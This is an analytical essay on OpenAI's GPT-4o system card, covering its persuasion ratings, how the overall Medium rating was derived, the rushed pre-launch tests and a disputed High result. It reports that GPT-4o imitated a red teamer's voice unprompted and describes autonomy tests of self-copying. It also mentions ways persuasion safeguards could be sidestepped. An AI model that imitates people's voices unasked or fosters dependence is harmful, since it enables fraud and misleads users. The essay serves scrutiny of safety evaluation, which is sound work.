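OpenAI was more cautious about some other kinds of speech. It restricted erotic and violent speech because this might be "more evocative or harmful" than the same content in text, though it cited no experiment showing a difference. It said its safeguards against spoken misinformation were undeveloped or unfinished, and pointed to its ban on deceptive uses, which it enforced through monitoring.

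OpenAI ran its automatic moderation model on written transcripts of the audio, so the filter could not distinguish a calm sentence from an impassioned one if the words were identical. The company had also seen anecdotal evidence that poor sound quality, background noise, echoes and interruptions, which are common in voice calls, could weaken GPT-4o's safeguards.

### Familiar voices and long relationships

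The published study did not test cloned or familiar voices. A message might be much more persuasive in the voice of a relative, a trusted broadcaster or a candidate than in a stranger's. OpenAI recognised that voice imitation could help people commit fraud or spread false information, so it limited GPT-4o to preset voices created with voice actors. It also ran a classifier during each conversation to block any other voice. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice.

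The underlying model could still imitate people, and in rare cases during testing it copied the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI published a recording in which the model shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the red teamer's.

The restriction to preset voices is itself a safeguard, which complicates the Low rating. A full test of the worst case before mitigation would have included imitated voices, perhaps of people the participants knew, copied with the participants' consent. If OpenAI used only the preset voices, its result helps predict what an ordinary ChatGPT user would hear but may understate what the model could do without the restriction.

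The voice study is also a poor guide to long relationships with the model. During early testing, OpenAI noticed people speaking to GPT-4o as if they had bonded with it, with remarks such as "This is our last day together." The company said these cases appeared harmless but called for longer-term research. It also warned that a human-like voice might lead users to trust the model too much, and that a model that remembers details about a user could encourage dependence.

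OpenAI did not report running the digital "friend" test from its 2023 policy. Someone who has talked to the same voice every evening for a year might be much more willing to take its advice, or might have learned when to ignore it. OpenAI's figures come from brief encounters, so they can't show which is more likely.

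## How did a borderline persuasion result set GPT-4o's overall rating?

OpenAI rated GPT-4o Medium risk overall because it used the highest rating at two steps. It based the persuasion rating on GPT-4o's text, which was rated higher than its voice, and then based the overall rating on persuasion, which was rated higher than the other three categories. If the text had been rated Low, the whole model would have been rated Low.

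### From the text result to the overall rating

OpenAI compared the text and voice results with thresholds it had set in advance. The text result was just above the threshold between Low and Medium, and the voice result was below it. OpenAI rated persuasion Medium overall on the scorecard. It didn't explain how it had combined the two results, but its definition of Medium supports using the higher one. A Medium model *can* produce content about as persuasive as typical human writing, so a model that does this in text meets the definition regardless of how persuasive its voice is. A propagandist would also choose the more persuasive format.

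The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and recommended pre-mitigation ratings of "borderline medium" for persuasion and Low for everything else. The scale has no borderline level, so the scorecard lists persuasion as "Medium". OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The company published the recommendation and the final scores but did not describe how leadership decided, so outsiders don't know whether anyone argued for Low.

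| Category | Rating | Main published results |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | With ten attempts at each hacking exercise, GPT-4o solved 19% at high-school level, 0% at college level and 1% at professional level |
| Biological threats | Low | GPT-4o scored 69% on questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting |
| Persuasion | Medium | Text beat professional articles in three of twelve comparisons; voice had 65% to 78% of the human effect |
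| Model autonomy | Low | In 100 trials, GPT-4o completed none of the tasks that test whether a model could copy and sustain itself |
| Overall | Medium | The highest of the four ratings |

Since the persuasion rating was itself the higher of two, the overall rating amounts to

max(text, voice, cybersecurity, biology, autonomy) = max(Medium, Low, Low, Low, Low) = Medium.

Under this rule, an extra test can raise a model's rating but never lower it. The voice study could have raised GPT-4o's rating to Medium if the text result had been Low, but it could not lower the Medium rating set by the text result.

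### How firm were the other three ratings?

The text result set the overall rating only because the other three categories were rated Low. The Low rating for cybersecurity looks safe, since GPT-4o failed almost every exercise above high-school level. The Low ratings for biological threats and model autonomy are more open to argument.

OpenAI's 2023 framework gave two ways for a model to reach Medium for autonomy. One was to carry out varied chains of actions robustly and acquire resources, which GPT-4o clearly could not do. The other was to complete well-specified coding tasks in a small or artificial code base, with basic supporting software. GPT-4o solved 63% of the problems in OpenAI's research coding interview at the first attempt, and 19% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems. OpenAI did not publish the success rate a model needed to meet this criterion,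 so a strict reader could call these results Medium. OpenAI judged that the model was not robust enough, because it often got stuck on simple mistakes.

For biology, OpenAI gave experts and novices questions about making a biological threat, and let them use the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse. OpenAI concluded that the model did not help enough to reach Medium. From OpenAI's chart of the results, Stein-Perlman thought GPT-4o clearly gave users a boost that OpenAI's text did not acknowledge. The rating also covers less than the framework's category, which groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together. The scorecard calls the category "Biological Threats", and OpenAI reported no tests of the other three.

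If OpenAI had rated either category Medium, GPT-4o would have been rated Medium overall even if its text had scored Low on persuasion, and persuasion would have attracted much less attention.

### Is the highest-category rule in the framework?

In the system card, OpenAI attributed the highest-category rule to its Preparedness Framework, but the 2023 text of the framework doesn't quite contain that rule. OpenAI wrote there that a rise in any single category is enough to trigger its commitments, even if the others don't change. It explained that this approach errs on the side of safety because capabilities in different fields improve at different speeds. The framework's sample scorecard has no row for an overall rating, and its rules about mitigation use the word "overall" without defining it.

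The system card's rule and the framework's rule lead to the same release decisions. OpenAI may deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score is Medium or below in every category, which is the same as requiring its highest score to be Medium or below. The card's rule is therefore a fair summary of the framework, and OpenAI did not hold GPT-4o to a stricter or looser standard.

The overall rating is the highest of the four category ratings, so a model that is Medium in all four has the same overall rating as GPT-4o, which was barely Medium in one. OpenAI had also warned in the framework that the categories were likely to interact. A model that was Medium for both persuasion and autonomy might find targets for a scam, write to them and keep up the correspondence by itself, which could be worse than either ability alone. Taking the highest rating ignores such interactions, so the overall rating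 is useful for checking the release rule and not much else. Readers need the separate ratings to understand what GPT-4o might do.

### Does the result fit the definition of Medium?

A Medium model persuades about as well as a typical op-ed or a conversation with a random person. OpenAI compared GPT-4o's text with articles by professionals, who should be at least as persuasive as typical writers. If the model roughly matched them in aggregate, it was clearly Medium, so it is odd that OpenAI placed it "marginally" over the Medium threshold.

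There are a few possible explanations. GPT-4o may have been well behind the professionals in aggregate, which OpenAI's wording allows. The professionals' articles may have been weaker than real op-eds, which also gain authority from the newspaper that prints them. Or OpenAI may have set its threshold higher than its definition suggests. The sample scorecard in the framework supports the last explanation, because its Medium model's political articles and chatbot significantly outperformed the human versions. By that standard, a model that won only three of twelve comparisons would be a borderline case.

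The Low rating for voice is harder to reconcile with the definition of Medium. A conversation with GPT-4o had 65% of the effect of a conversation with another person, and one could reasonably call that "comparable". OpenAI's definition of Low doesn't resolve this, because its benchmark is a low-quality article and OpenAI reported no test of one. Readers therefore can't tell how far GPT-4o exceeded that benchmark.

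A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model belongs to whichever benchmark its effect is closer to. In the voice study, human conversations moved party preferences by 8.85 points and GPT-4o's by 5.74, if the chart's figures are matched to the treatments correctly. The model fell 3.11 points short of the human, so it would be closer to the low-quality article only if such an article moved preferences by more than

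5.74 − 3.11 = 2.63 points.

For audio clips, the human effect was 7.82 points and GPT-4o's was 6.08, so the corresponding figure is 4.34. OpenAI called low-quality articles "low-impact", which suggests that their effect is small and that voice should be rated Medium. But even a poor article may shift people's survey answers by several points right after they read it, so a Low rating is also defensible.

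### What the unpublished thresholds would decide

Whether OpenAI rated GPT-4o too high, too low or correctly depends mostly on where it put the cut-off. The table applies some possible cut-offs to the published results. The percentages in the first two rows are only examples.

| Medium begins when the model... | Text | Voice | Fits OpenAI's ratings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| has at least half the human effect | Medium, unless it trailed badly in aggregate | Medium | No |
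| has at least 90% of the human effect | Medium if its aggregate effect was that high | Low | Possibly |
| beats humans in some comparisons | Medium | Low | Yes |
| beats humans in aggregate | Low | Low | No |

The third cut-off fits best. It makes the text Medium and the voice Low, and it explains the word "marginally" if OpenAI required about three wins. The second cut-off also fits if GPT-4o's text was only just above 90%. OpenAI may have used different cut-offs for text and voice, which would allow more combinations.

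A reader who interprets "comparable" loosely will prefer the first cut-off and conclude that OpenAI was too lenient, because the text result would then be comfortably Medium and the voice result would be Medium too. The scorecard would stay the same, since persuasion and the model as a whole were already rated Medium. OpenAI would only have to drop the word "borderline", which suggests that GPT-4o was about as far from High as a Medium model can be.

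The opposite complaint, that GPT-4o's text persuasion should have been rated Low, is the weakest of the readings unless the model was far behind people in aggregate. OpenAI wrote its Medium definition around ordinary human persuasion, and a model that can produce near-professional writing at almost no cost fits that definition. The complaint assumes that Medium requires a model to match or beat people in general. Isolated wins then shouldn't count, particularly as some may be due to chance or to a chatbot's advantage over an article. Under this reading, the whole model would also be rated Low.

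On the written definition alone, Medium is the right rating for GPT-4o's text persuasion, and OpenAI probably understated how clearly the model met that definition. None of the published results comes close to supporting a High rating, although OpenAI reportedly had an internal finding that suggested one.

An outside check would have made the choice of cut-off less troubling. OpenAI had promised in the framework that qualified third parties would audit its scorecard evaluations by reproducing the results or reviewing the method. It left the frequency of audits to the Safety Advisory Group and the leadership, and it reported no audit of the persuasion study. Pre-registration doesn't show that the threshold was sensible. Mowshowitz had observed in 2023 that the framework relied on OpenAI to honour its spirit and not game the metrics, and outsiders must rely on the same good faith here because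 the cut-off is unpublished.

### The missing post-mitigation score

The Safety Advisory Group rated GPT-4o "before mitigations". OpenAI had promised a second score for the model with its safeguards in place, and in its sample scorecard, persuasion dropped from Medium to Low after mitigations. The GPT-4o scorecard has only one persuasion score. OpenAI reported no test of whether its safeguards made the model less persuasive, even though the web version of the card opens by stating that release depends on the post-mitigation score.

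The lack of a score with safeguards did not affect whether OpenAI could release GPT-4o. Safeguards should lower a model's risk or leave it unchanged, so a model rated Medium without them should be no worse than Medium with them. A second experiment would have taken time and money and would have been very unlikely to change the decision. The second score would be essential for a model rated High without safeguards.

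The single score may already describe a model with safeguards. OpenAI did not say which version of GPT-4o wrote the articles and ran the chatbot. If it was the ordinary version, with its refusals in place, the published rating is close to a post-mitigation score, and the worst-case score that the framework required is missing.

*Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI published with the 2025 revision, described the old scorecard as a report on capabilities, meaning whether a model had crossed a threshold that posed risks. It announced separate "Safeguards Reports" on the design and effectiveness of protections. That fits the GPT-4o evaluation, in which OpenAI measured how persuasive the model was but not the effect of its safeguards.

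GPT-4o's main safeguards against political persuasion were rules for users. OpenAI's *Model Card for GPT-4o*, a version of the system card prepared for a US government procurement programme, lists them. Users may not engage in political campaigning or lobbying, produce campaign material aimed at particular demographics, spread disinformation or impersonate people without consent. OpenAI enforced such rules through monitoring, which may deter some users and catch others. But the rules do not make an article on the minimum wage any less convincing, so repeating the persuasion experiment could not show that they had reduced GPT-4o's risk to Low.

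An experiment could measure the effect of refusals, but refusals are difficult to apply to persuasion. In the same document, OpenAI lists personalised messages to potential customers and marketing content among GPT-4o's intended uses, while personalised campaign material is forbidden. Both tasks use the same ability, and a political consultant could describe a voter as a customer. A model that refused every request for persuasive writing would lose much of its commercial value, and refusing only political requests would be open to Mowshowitz's objection that the model stays just as persuasive on other subjects. So the drop from Medium to Low in the sample scorecard was probably optimistic, and a real post-mitigation score for GPT-4o might well have stayed at Medium.

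### What the rating changed

The Medium rating did not affect whether OpenAI could deploy GPT-4o, because the framework's restrictions start at High. People had been using GPT-4o for text since May, while its voice, rated Low, was only beginning to reach paying subscribers when the card appeared.

OpenAI had added to this confusion in May 2024, when it publicly promised not to release a new model that crossed a "Medium" threshold until safeguards brought its score back to Medium. Taken literally, this makes little sense, because a model that has just crossed into Medium already scores Medium. OpenAI stated the rule correctly in the August card: a model that passes the High threshold must wait until mitigations lower its score to Medium. Fortune (2025) summarised the old policy in the same way, as a promise not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk".

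A Medium rating could still be useful as a warning. OpenAI's rules apply when it forecasts that a model will reach High, as well as when one does, and the company had said that tracking gradations of risk would help it prepare in time. The rating's value as a warning depends mainly on how fast persuasion was improving from one model to the next. OpenAI published no forecast with the rating and no earlier score on the same test, so outsiders couldn't use the rating to judge how soon a successor might reach High.

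### How the press reported it

The Verge, in an article that beSpacific excerpted, accurately reported that GPT-4o's overall level came from the highest of four category ratings, that only persuasion was rated above Low, and that GPT-4o's text was more persuasive than human writing in some cases but not overall. The headline called GPT-4o a "medium" risk, which was correct under OpenAI's rule but left out the three Low ratings.

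Other outlets also distinguished text from voice. Pastor's *Beware of Falling in Love With Your Chatbot* reported that voice posed a low risk and that text had marginally crossed into Medium. DT Next's *Latest AI model poses ‘medium risk’ for political persuasion via text* made the distinction in its headline. But it wrote that OpenAI had "admitted" the risk, which suggests the company had been exposed, when it was publishing a scheduled rating under its own policy.

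GPT-4o's voice was rated Low for persuasion, and the whole model would have been rated Low if OpenAI had tested only voice. Two publications got this backwards. Chris McKay, founder of the AI news site Maginative, wrote in *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures* that the borderline Medium rating was for persuasion "particularly in audio". Tom's Guide's *GPT-4o voice is so good it could make users 'emotionally attached'* attributed the rating solely to the model's speech.

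A hurried reader could mistakenly attribute the Medium rating to GPT-4o's voice. Most of the system card is about voice, including an alarming recording in which the model imitates a user. In the summary at the top of the web version, OpenAI wrote that voice did not meaningfully increase the risks, and in the next sentence rated persuasion as borderline Medium without mentioning text. A talking machine also seems more likely to persuade people than a written article.

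McKay made a second error, writing that the rating had prompted additional safety measures before release, and took these as evidence of OpenAI's commitment to preventing misuse. The framework required no such measures for a Medium rating. OpenAI described many safeguards, such as preset voices and a filter for erotic and violent speech, but it introduced them for other problems and did not connect any of them to the persuasion score.

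## What did OpenAI know at the May launch, and why did the card come in August?

OpenAI had probably settled on a Medium rating for GPT-4o before it launched the model on 13 May 2024, but at launch it said only that no category was above Medium. It published the four ratings and the evidence for them 87 days later. In May it had promised a card that would cover voice as well as text, and it did not begin releasing voice until the end of July. That is a fair reason for the full card to come late but a poor one for holding back the text ratings, since the public was already using GPT-4o for text.

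Events after the launch are more seriously disputed. *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reported that a researcher at OpenAI later found signs that GPT-4o was a High risk for persuasion, which would have barred its release. OpenAI replied that the tests behind this finding were flawed.

### From April to August

Most of what outsiders know about the weeks before the launch comes from a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal reprinted. The Post spoke to three people familiar with the testing and to a representative of OpenAI's Preparedness team, all of whom asked for anonymity. The representative had realised that time would be tight, and in April he spoke to company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an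 earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so that it could start testing as soon as it had the model. It booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o with text and image input but only text output. Its voice feature, Advanced Voice Mode, came eleven weeks later. Altman posted on 25 July that a limited alpha trial would start the following week (Digital Trends, *ChatGPT’s highly anticipated Advanced Voice could arrive ‘next week’*, 2024), and OpenAI announced on 30 July that it had begun (Engadget, *OpenAI rolls out advanced Voice Mode and no, it won't sound like*, 2024). Only a small number of paying subscribers got the feature at first, and OpenAI hoped to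 include the rest by autumn (Axios, 2024).

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early March | Outside red teamers start testing early versions of GPT-4o |
| April | The Preparedness team and company leaders agree on the fallback plan |
| Probably early May | The team runs its tests in about a week |
| 8 May | Date on a scorecard that OpenAI later added to its launch post |
| 13 May | OpenAI launches GPT-4o for text and says that no category is above Medium |
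| Late June | The main period of red teaming ends |
| By 12 July | The Washington Post reports that OpenAI rushed the tests |
| By 26 July | OpenAI adds an overall Medium rating to the launch post |
| 30 July | The alpha of Advanced Voice Mode begins |
| 8 August | OpenAI publishes the system card |
| 27 September | The Wall Street Journal reports a problem with persuasion |
| 1 October | Kahn and colleagues report the possible High rating |

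The red teaming that ran until late June was largely about speech, so its late finish is not evidence that OpenAI released the text model untested. Every version the outside testers used could produce audio, and in the last of four phases 65 testers spoke to GPT-4o through the iPhone app. OpenAI counted more than 70 outside experts in its launch post and more than 100 in the August card, so it probably recruited about 30 more after the text launch.

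### What OpenAI said in May

In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o "does not score above Medium risk in any of these categories". It didn't say which category, if any, was Medium. Each of the four could be Low or Medium, so sixteen scorecards fit the statement, including one with Low in every category. Readers could learn very little from this except that OpenAI's rules allowed the release.

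Stein-Perlman suspected that OpenAI had chosen this wording because it hadn't decided between Low and Medium in some categories. A "Risk Scorecard" later added to the launch post counts somewhat against this. He worked out from archived copies that OpenAI had added it between 24 and 26 July. It was dated 8 May and rated the model Medium overall, both before and after mitigation, but didn't rate the separate categories. The post now includes those ratings too, with Medium for persuasion and Low for the other three.

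If the date is right, OpenAI had chosen an overall rating five days before the launch. The overall rating matches the highest category rating, so at least one category would have been Medium by then, most likely persuasion. The date can't be a mistake for 8 August, because the scorecard was already online in July. But it may be the date OpenAI ran the tests rather than the date it chose the rating. OpenAI also apparently added the separate categories only after Stein-Perlman complained in early August that they were missing.

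The scorecard on the launch page also includes a persuasion rating for the model with its safeguards in place, which the system card lacks. That rating is Medium, the same as without them. OpenAI wrote in May that it had tested both versions, using custom fine-tuning and prompts. It gave no results for either, so the safeguards may have made GPT-4o slightly less persuasive or had no effect.

### How rushed were the tests?

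The Post reported that testers compressed the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. Before the testing began, OpenAI had invited staff to a party to celebrate the model. One person told the Post, in the report the Sun Journal reprinted, that the company planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Other outlets covered the story, including the Washington Examiner, whose *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* (2024) summarised it on 12 July.

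The launch party is weak evidence of recklessness, because companies plan launches in advance and the Post reported that employees expected the model to pass. The timing of the notice to the Safety Advisory Group is more troubling. If the team spent a week on the tests and OpenAI settled the rating by 8 May, the group may have had only a few days' notice, or may have been reading results as they came in.

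OpenAI denied that it had been careless but did not dispute that the work was rushed. The Preparedness representative said a week was enough to complete the tests, though he admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners". She pointed out that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and said it had committed to allowing more time in future.

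Kahn and colleagues gave a harsher account in October. Their source said that the teams had nine days for their safety assessments and worked more than twenty hours a day to meet the launch date. The nine days may include work outside the Preparedness Framework, so the figure needn't conflict with one week. OpenAI's representative said that the teams had completed the tests, but Kahn and colleagues reported that testing was not entirely finished or verified at the launch, and that the safety team had made only a preliminary judgement that GPT-4o was safe. Both accounts could be true if the team had run every test but not checked all the results.

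Nine twenty-hour days come to 180 hours, or four and a half ordinary working weeks for each person. Such long days can give researchers some of the time they need to write prompts and analyse data, at the risk of more mistakes, but they can't shorten the wait for participants in an experiment.

The sources blamed the deadline on Google, which was due to present new AI products at its I/O conference on 14 May. According to one of them, the safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but this time she said the date could not change. OpenAI denied that a competitor had set the date and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. The circumstances favour the sources' account. OpenAI launched one day before Google's event, and it would probably not have needed a fallback model if it had been free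 to wait for its tests.

Some of the other testimony in the Post's report is less relevant to GPT-4o. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he was complaining about the company's culture in general. William Saunders, a research engineer, had noticed a pattern of rushed safety work before launches, but he left OpenAI in February, before the May tests.

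A short final round of testing is not necessarily dangerous. Stein-Perlman, though critical of OpenAI on other grounds, thought a company could reasonably skip testing the final model if a recent version had scored well below the limit. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had evaluated GPT-4o throughout development, with "a final sweep before model launch". The hurried week may have been this sweep, in which case OpenAI would already have had results from earlier versions.

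But OpenAI's policy did not rely on such a margin. OpenAI (2023) promised in the Preparedness Framework to run its evaluations before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. The last stages of training shape how a model writes and converses, so tests of an earlier version may predict the final model's persuasiveness less well than its knowledge of biology.

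The fallback plan was a sensible precaution against a bad result before 13 May, but it was less useful after that, when OpenAI would have had to replace a model people were already using. The earlier version might also have been just as persuasive.

### Which persuasion tests came before the launch?

OpenAI did not date either of its persuasion studies in the card, but the voice study must have taken at least eight days, not counting recruitment or analysis, because researchers surveyed participants again a week after they had heard a clip or held a conversation.

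OpenAI therefore almost certainly ran the voice study outside the hurried period, either before it, on an earlier version of the model, or after the text launch. The later date is more likely, because OpenAI had no plans to release voice in May. The text study probably came first, since OpenAI described the voice method as updated.

OpenAI could have run the text study within a week, since it reported no follow-up survey for the study and researchers can recruit thousands of people online in a few days. If OpenAI had finished the study by 8 May, the Medium rating at launch probably came from the same results as the August rating, including the three wins in twelve. If not, the launch rating rested on evidence that OpenAI did not describe, and the published text study may have replaced that evidence later.

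In May, OpenAI said that GPT-4o as a whole was not above Medium for persuasion, although it may not yet have had a result for voice. Any such gap did little harm, because the public couldn't use the voice feature then and OpenAI later rated its persuasion risk Low.

### Did OpenAI have a duty to publish sooner?

Stein-Perlman argued that OpenAI had explicitly committed in the framework to publishing a scorecard and had failed to do so at the launch. Two passages support him. OpenAI promised to maintain a "dynamic (i.e., frequently updated) Scorecard" with the risk in each category before and after mitigation. It also presented the scorecard as one of the framework's three sections, in which it would "indicate our current assessments" of each risk, and left the details of its evaluations to that section. Since the framework is public, a reader would expect to find the ratings in it.

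On the other hand, "explicit" is a little too strong, because OpenAI never wrote that it would publish the ratings, and it set no date. Where it discussed who would see its reports and decisions, it mentioned the board and its own staff. A promise to keep an up-to-date scorecard in a public document is close to a promise to publish one, but it didn't commit OpenAI to publishing on launch day.

OpenAI is more open to criticism over the words "frequently updated". When it launched GPT-4o, almost five months after publishing the framework, it had not yet replaced the illustrative scorecard with real ratings. The scorecard it added in July gave only an overall rating, although OpenAI had promised to cover each category.

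The voluntary commitments OpenAI made to the White House in July 2023 are clearer about publication. The signatories agreed to publish reports on all significant new models they released to the public. The reports were to include the results of adversarial testing and whatever safety evaluations the companies could responsibly disclose. OpenAI accepted that the commitments applied to GPT-4o. It wrote in May that it had evaluated the model in line with them, and cited them in August when explaining why it was sharing the card.

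These commitments also had no deadline, so the card fulfilled them, though late. But they called for the results of tests of a model's "fitness for deployment", and such results are most useful to the public when the company deploys the model. OpenAI had published GPT-4's system card in the same month as the model. One person who replied to Stein-Perlman hoped OpenAI was privately giving the federal government more detail than it gave the public. It may have done so, but a private report would not have met a commitment to publish.

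OpenAI had never accepted a deadline, so it did not miss one. Stein-Perlman's stronger complaint was that in May, OpenAI took credit for evaluating GPT-4o under its framework without acknowledging that the scorecard was still missing. He thought it would probably have been fine for the company to say it was behind schedule and explain its plan.

### Was the voice release a good reason to wait?

On launch day, OpenAI promised further details on "the full range of GPT-4o's modalities" in a forthcoming system card. That was the closest it came to explaining the delay, and it gave no reason in the card for publishing it in August.

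The explanation fits the card's contents. Much of the card is about speech, including safeguards that OpenAI was still building in May. METR and Apollo Research did their work after the text launch, so a card in May would have lacked their assessments, and probably the voice persuasion study too.

OpenAI published the card nine days after the first subscribers got Advanced Voice Mode, so that group could not read about the feature's risks before using it. Most subscribers were still waiting for the feature and did have that chance.

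The Decoder treated the delay to the voice feature as another sign of OpenAI's rush, while Held cited the decision to hold features back as a sign of care. Both views have some merit, since OpenAI announced the voice feature before it was ready and then took extra time to prepare it. In May, the company said it still had to work on technical infrastructure and ease of use as well as safety, so safety testing may account for only part of the wait.

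None of this explains why the text ratings had to wait. If the scorecard's date is right, OpenAI had an overall rating before the launch. The four category ratings would have fit on one line of the launch post, and the August card describes the text persuasion study in three sentences. If it had finished the study by then, OpenAI could have published both in May and added the voice results later.

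The European Parliament elections in June and the British general election in July fell within those 87 days. A published Medium rating for persuasion would have given researchers and election officials a reason to examine GPT-4o's political uses.

OpenAI may also have delayed the card to resolve the disputed persuasion result. If its researchers had obtained higher ratings after the launch, OpenAI would have had good reason to find out why before publishing a final rating. This is speculation, since neither OpenAI nor Kahn and colleagues linked the retest to the delay.

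### The reported High result

On 27 September 2024, two days after Murati announced her departure, The Wall Street Journal was the first to report that GPT-4o had exceeded OpenAI's internal standards for persuasion. Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024) summarised the article that day as an account of rushed launches and inadequate safety testing at a company in turmoil.

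Kahn and colleagues added the detail about the rating four days later. A single source told them that, after the launch, a safety researcher discovered that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion and told others at the company that it might actually be High. They wrote that multiple sources had confirmed the parts of the timeline that the Journal had already reported.

The disputed scores were presumably above Medium, because the source specified High and OpenAI's reply referred to "higher ratings" after the rollout. Without those details, the claim that GPT-4o exceeded a threshold could also mean that its text persuasion rating passed from Low to Medium.

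The framework's benchmark for High is a "country-wide change agent", a term it doesn't define, and a survey experiment could hardly show that GPT-4o matched one. The researcher presumably compared GPT-4o's score with a numerical cut-off, perhaps a multiple of the human effect. If OpenAI had set that cut-off too low, GPT-4o could have reached it in a sound test and still been much less persuasive than the written definition requires.

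OpenAI had promised that it would "not continue with deployment" of a High model until safeguards reduced the risk. It probably had unreleased models in mind, but the wording can reasonably include one already in use. On that reading, a confirmed High rating would have required OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o, restrict it to trusted users or find safeguards that made it much less useful for persuasion.

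Under OpenAI's procedure, the Preparedness team could ask the Safety Advisory Group for an urgent review when the company's understanding of a model's safety changed and the risk was severe. A researcher's warning that GPT-4o might be High was therefore not yet a High rating. The group could have been right to reject the warning even if the researcher was right to raise it.

### How convincing is OpenAI's explanation?

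OpenAI denied Kahn and colleagues' account, but it did not deny that later tests had produced higher ratings. It said those ratings came from a methodological flaw and did not reflect GPT-4o's actual risk. In its reply, OpenAI did not say what the flaw was.

A flaw is quite plausible. The human articles might be weak, or participants might guess what the researchers hoped to find and answer accordingly. If people who disliked the chatbot's arguments left early, the remaining participants would make it look more persuasive than it was. In 2025, an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Fortune that persuasion is hard to evaluate before a model's release.

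That difficulty is also a reason to doubt the Medium rating. If OpenAI's researchers could get persuasion wrong with more time after the launch, they could also have got it wrong in the week before it. A flaw in the earlier tests might have made GPT-4o look less persuasive than it was.

People tend to look harder for mistakes in results they don't want. Suppose one persuasion test in ten rates a model too high and one in ten rates it too low. A company that rechecks only the high ratings will correct the overestimates and keep the underestimates, even if every flaw it finds is real. OpenAI may have checked both sets of tests with equal care, but it has not described how it checked either.

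OpenAI also told Kahn and colleagues that hundreds of millions of people had safely used GPT-4o since May, which gave it confidence in its assessment. This is weak evidence about persuasion because the most likely victims are people who read what a propagandist or scammer has produced with the model, and they may never have used ChatGPT. If this material changed a small share of their opinions, neither they nor OpenAI would be likely to notice.

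### What records would settle the matter?

OpenAI did not mention a retest in the August card. Kahn and colleagues did not say when the researcher made the discovery, so it may have come after the card's publication. If it came before, OpenAI left out a result that readers needed, even if the company had good reason to reject it. A sentence naming the flaw and giving the corrected score would have answered most of the questions.

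The relevant documents should exist, because OpenAI promised to document its reports and decisions under the framework and to make them visible to the board and, with some redactions, to staff.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The method and data of the post-launch tests | How high GPT-4o scored, and whether the flaw was large enough to explain it |
| The pre-registered thresholds | Which score counted as High, and when OpenAI chose it |
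| The Preparedness team's monthly reports from May onwards | When the result emerged, and whether the board heard about it |
| The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | Whether the group reviewed the result, and why it rejected it |
| Any repeat of the tests without the flaw | Whether GPT-4o then scored Medium |

A successful repeat would be the best evidence for OpenAI's position, because a flaw makes a High score unreliable but doesn't show that the correct score was Medium. The thresholds would be nearly as useful, since they would show whether the researcher and OpenAI defined High the same way.

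Outsiders can't see any of these records. Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher then at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, said in the Post's July report that the public had "no meaningful assurances" that AI companies follow their internal policies faithfully or support them with credible methods. For GPT-4o's persuasion rating, the public has one anonymous account of a possible High result and OpenAI's denial.

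## What do independent experiments show about how persuasive GPT-4o is?

Experiments outside OpenAI broadly support a Medium rating for GPT-4o's text. In single messages, AI models were about as persuasive as human writers. In written conversation, they were more persuasive than most people, and a small part of the effect lasted for months. These experiments don't show that GPT-4o could swing an election, because researchers usually paid people to read or chat and asked for their opinions immediately afterwards. Several experiments also used models closely related to GPT-4o, or combined its results with those of other models.

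### Does AI writing match human writing?

The largest test of short political messages took place in April and May 2024, around the time of GPT-4o's launch. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025, first released as the "log scaling law" preprint), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues assigned 25,982 American adults to read a message of 150 to 250 words by one of 24 language models, one by human researchers, or nothing. Participants then gave their opinion on one of ten policy issues. A message by a model of average size moved opinions by 5.77 percentage points relative to the control group. No model, including GPT-4o's predecessor GPT-4 Turbo, wrote significantly more persuasive messages than the human researchers.

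Much weaker models did nearly as well. Qwen1.5-7B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, was about as persuasive as GPT-4 Turbo. Larger models seemed to be more persuasive mainly because their messages were more coherent and stayed on the assigned topic, and the best models already did this as well as the test could measure. Models far less capable than GPT-4o had already met OpenAI's written definition of Medium.

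*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI and human messages across studies that compared them directly. The pooled estimate favoured AI by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that interval runs from 1.2 points in favour of humans to 2.3 points in favour of AI. This is an average, so particular models, topics or formats could differ by more. The result is consistent with OpenAI's finding that GPT-4o's text was no more persuasive than professional writing in aggregate.

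### How does AI compare with people in conversation?

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, arranged 600 ten-minute debates with 900 participants. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and rated their agreement on a five-point scale before and after. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

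When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than in ordinary debates between people. This means that when GPT-4 and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812). Without the details, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

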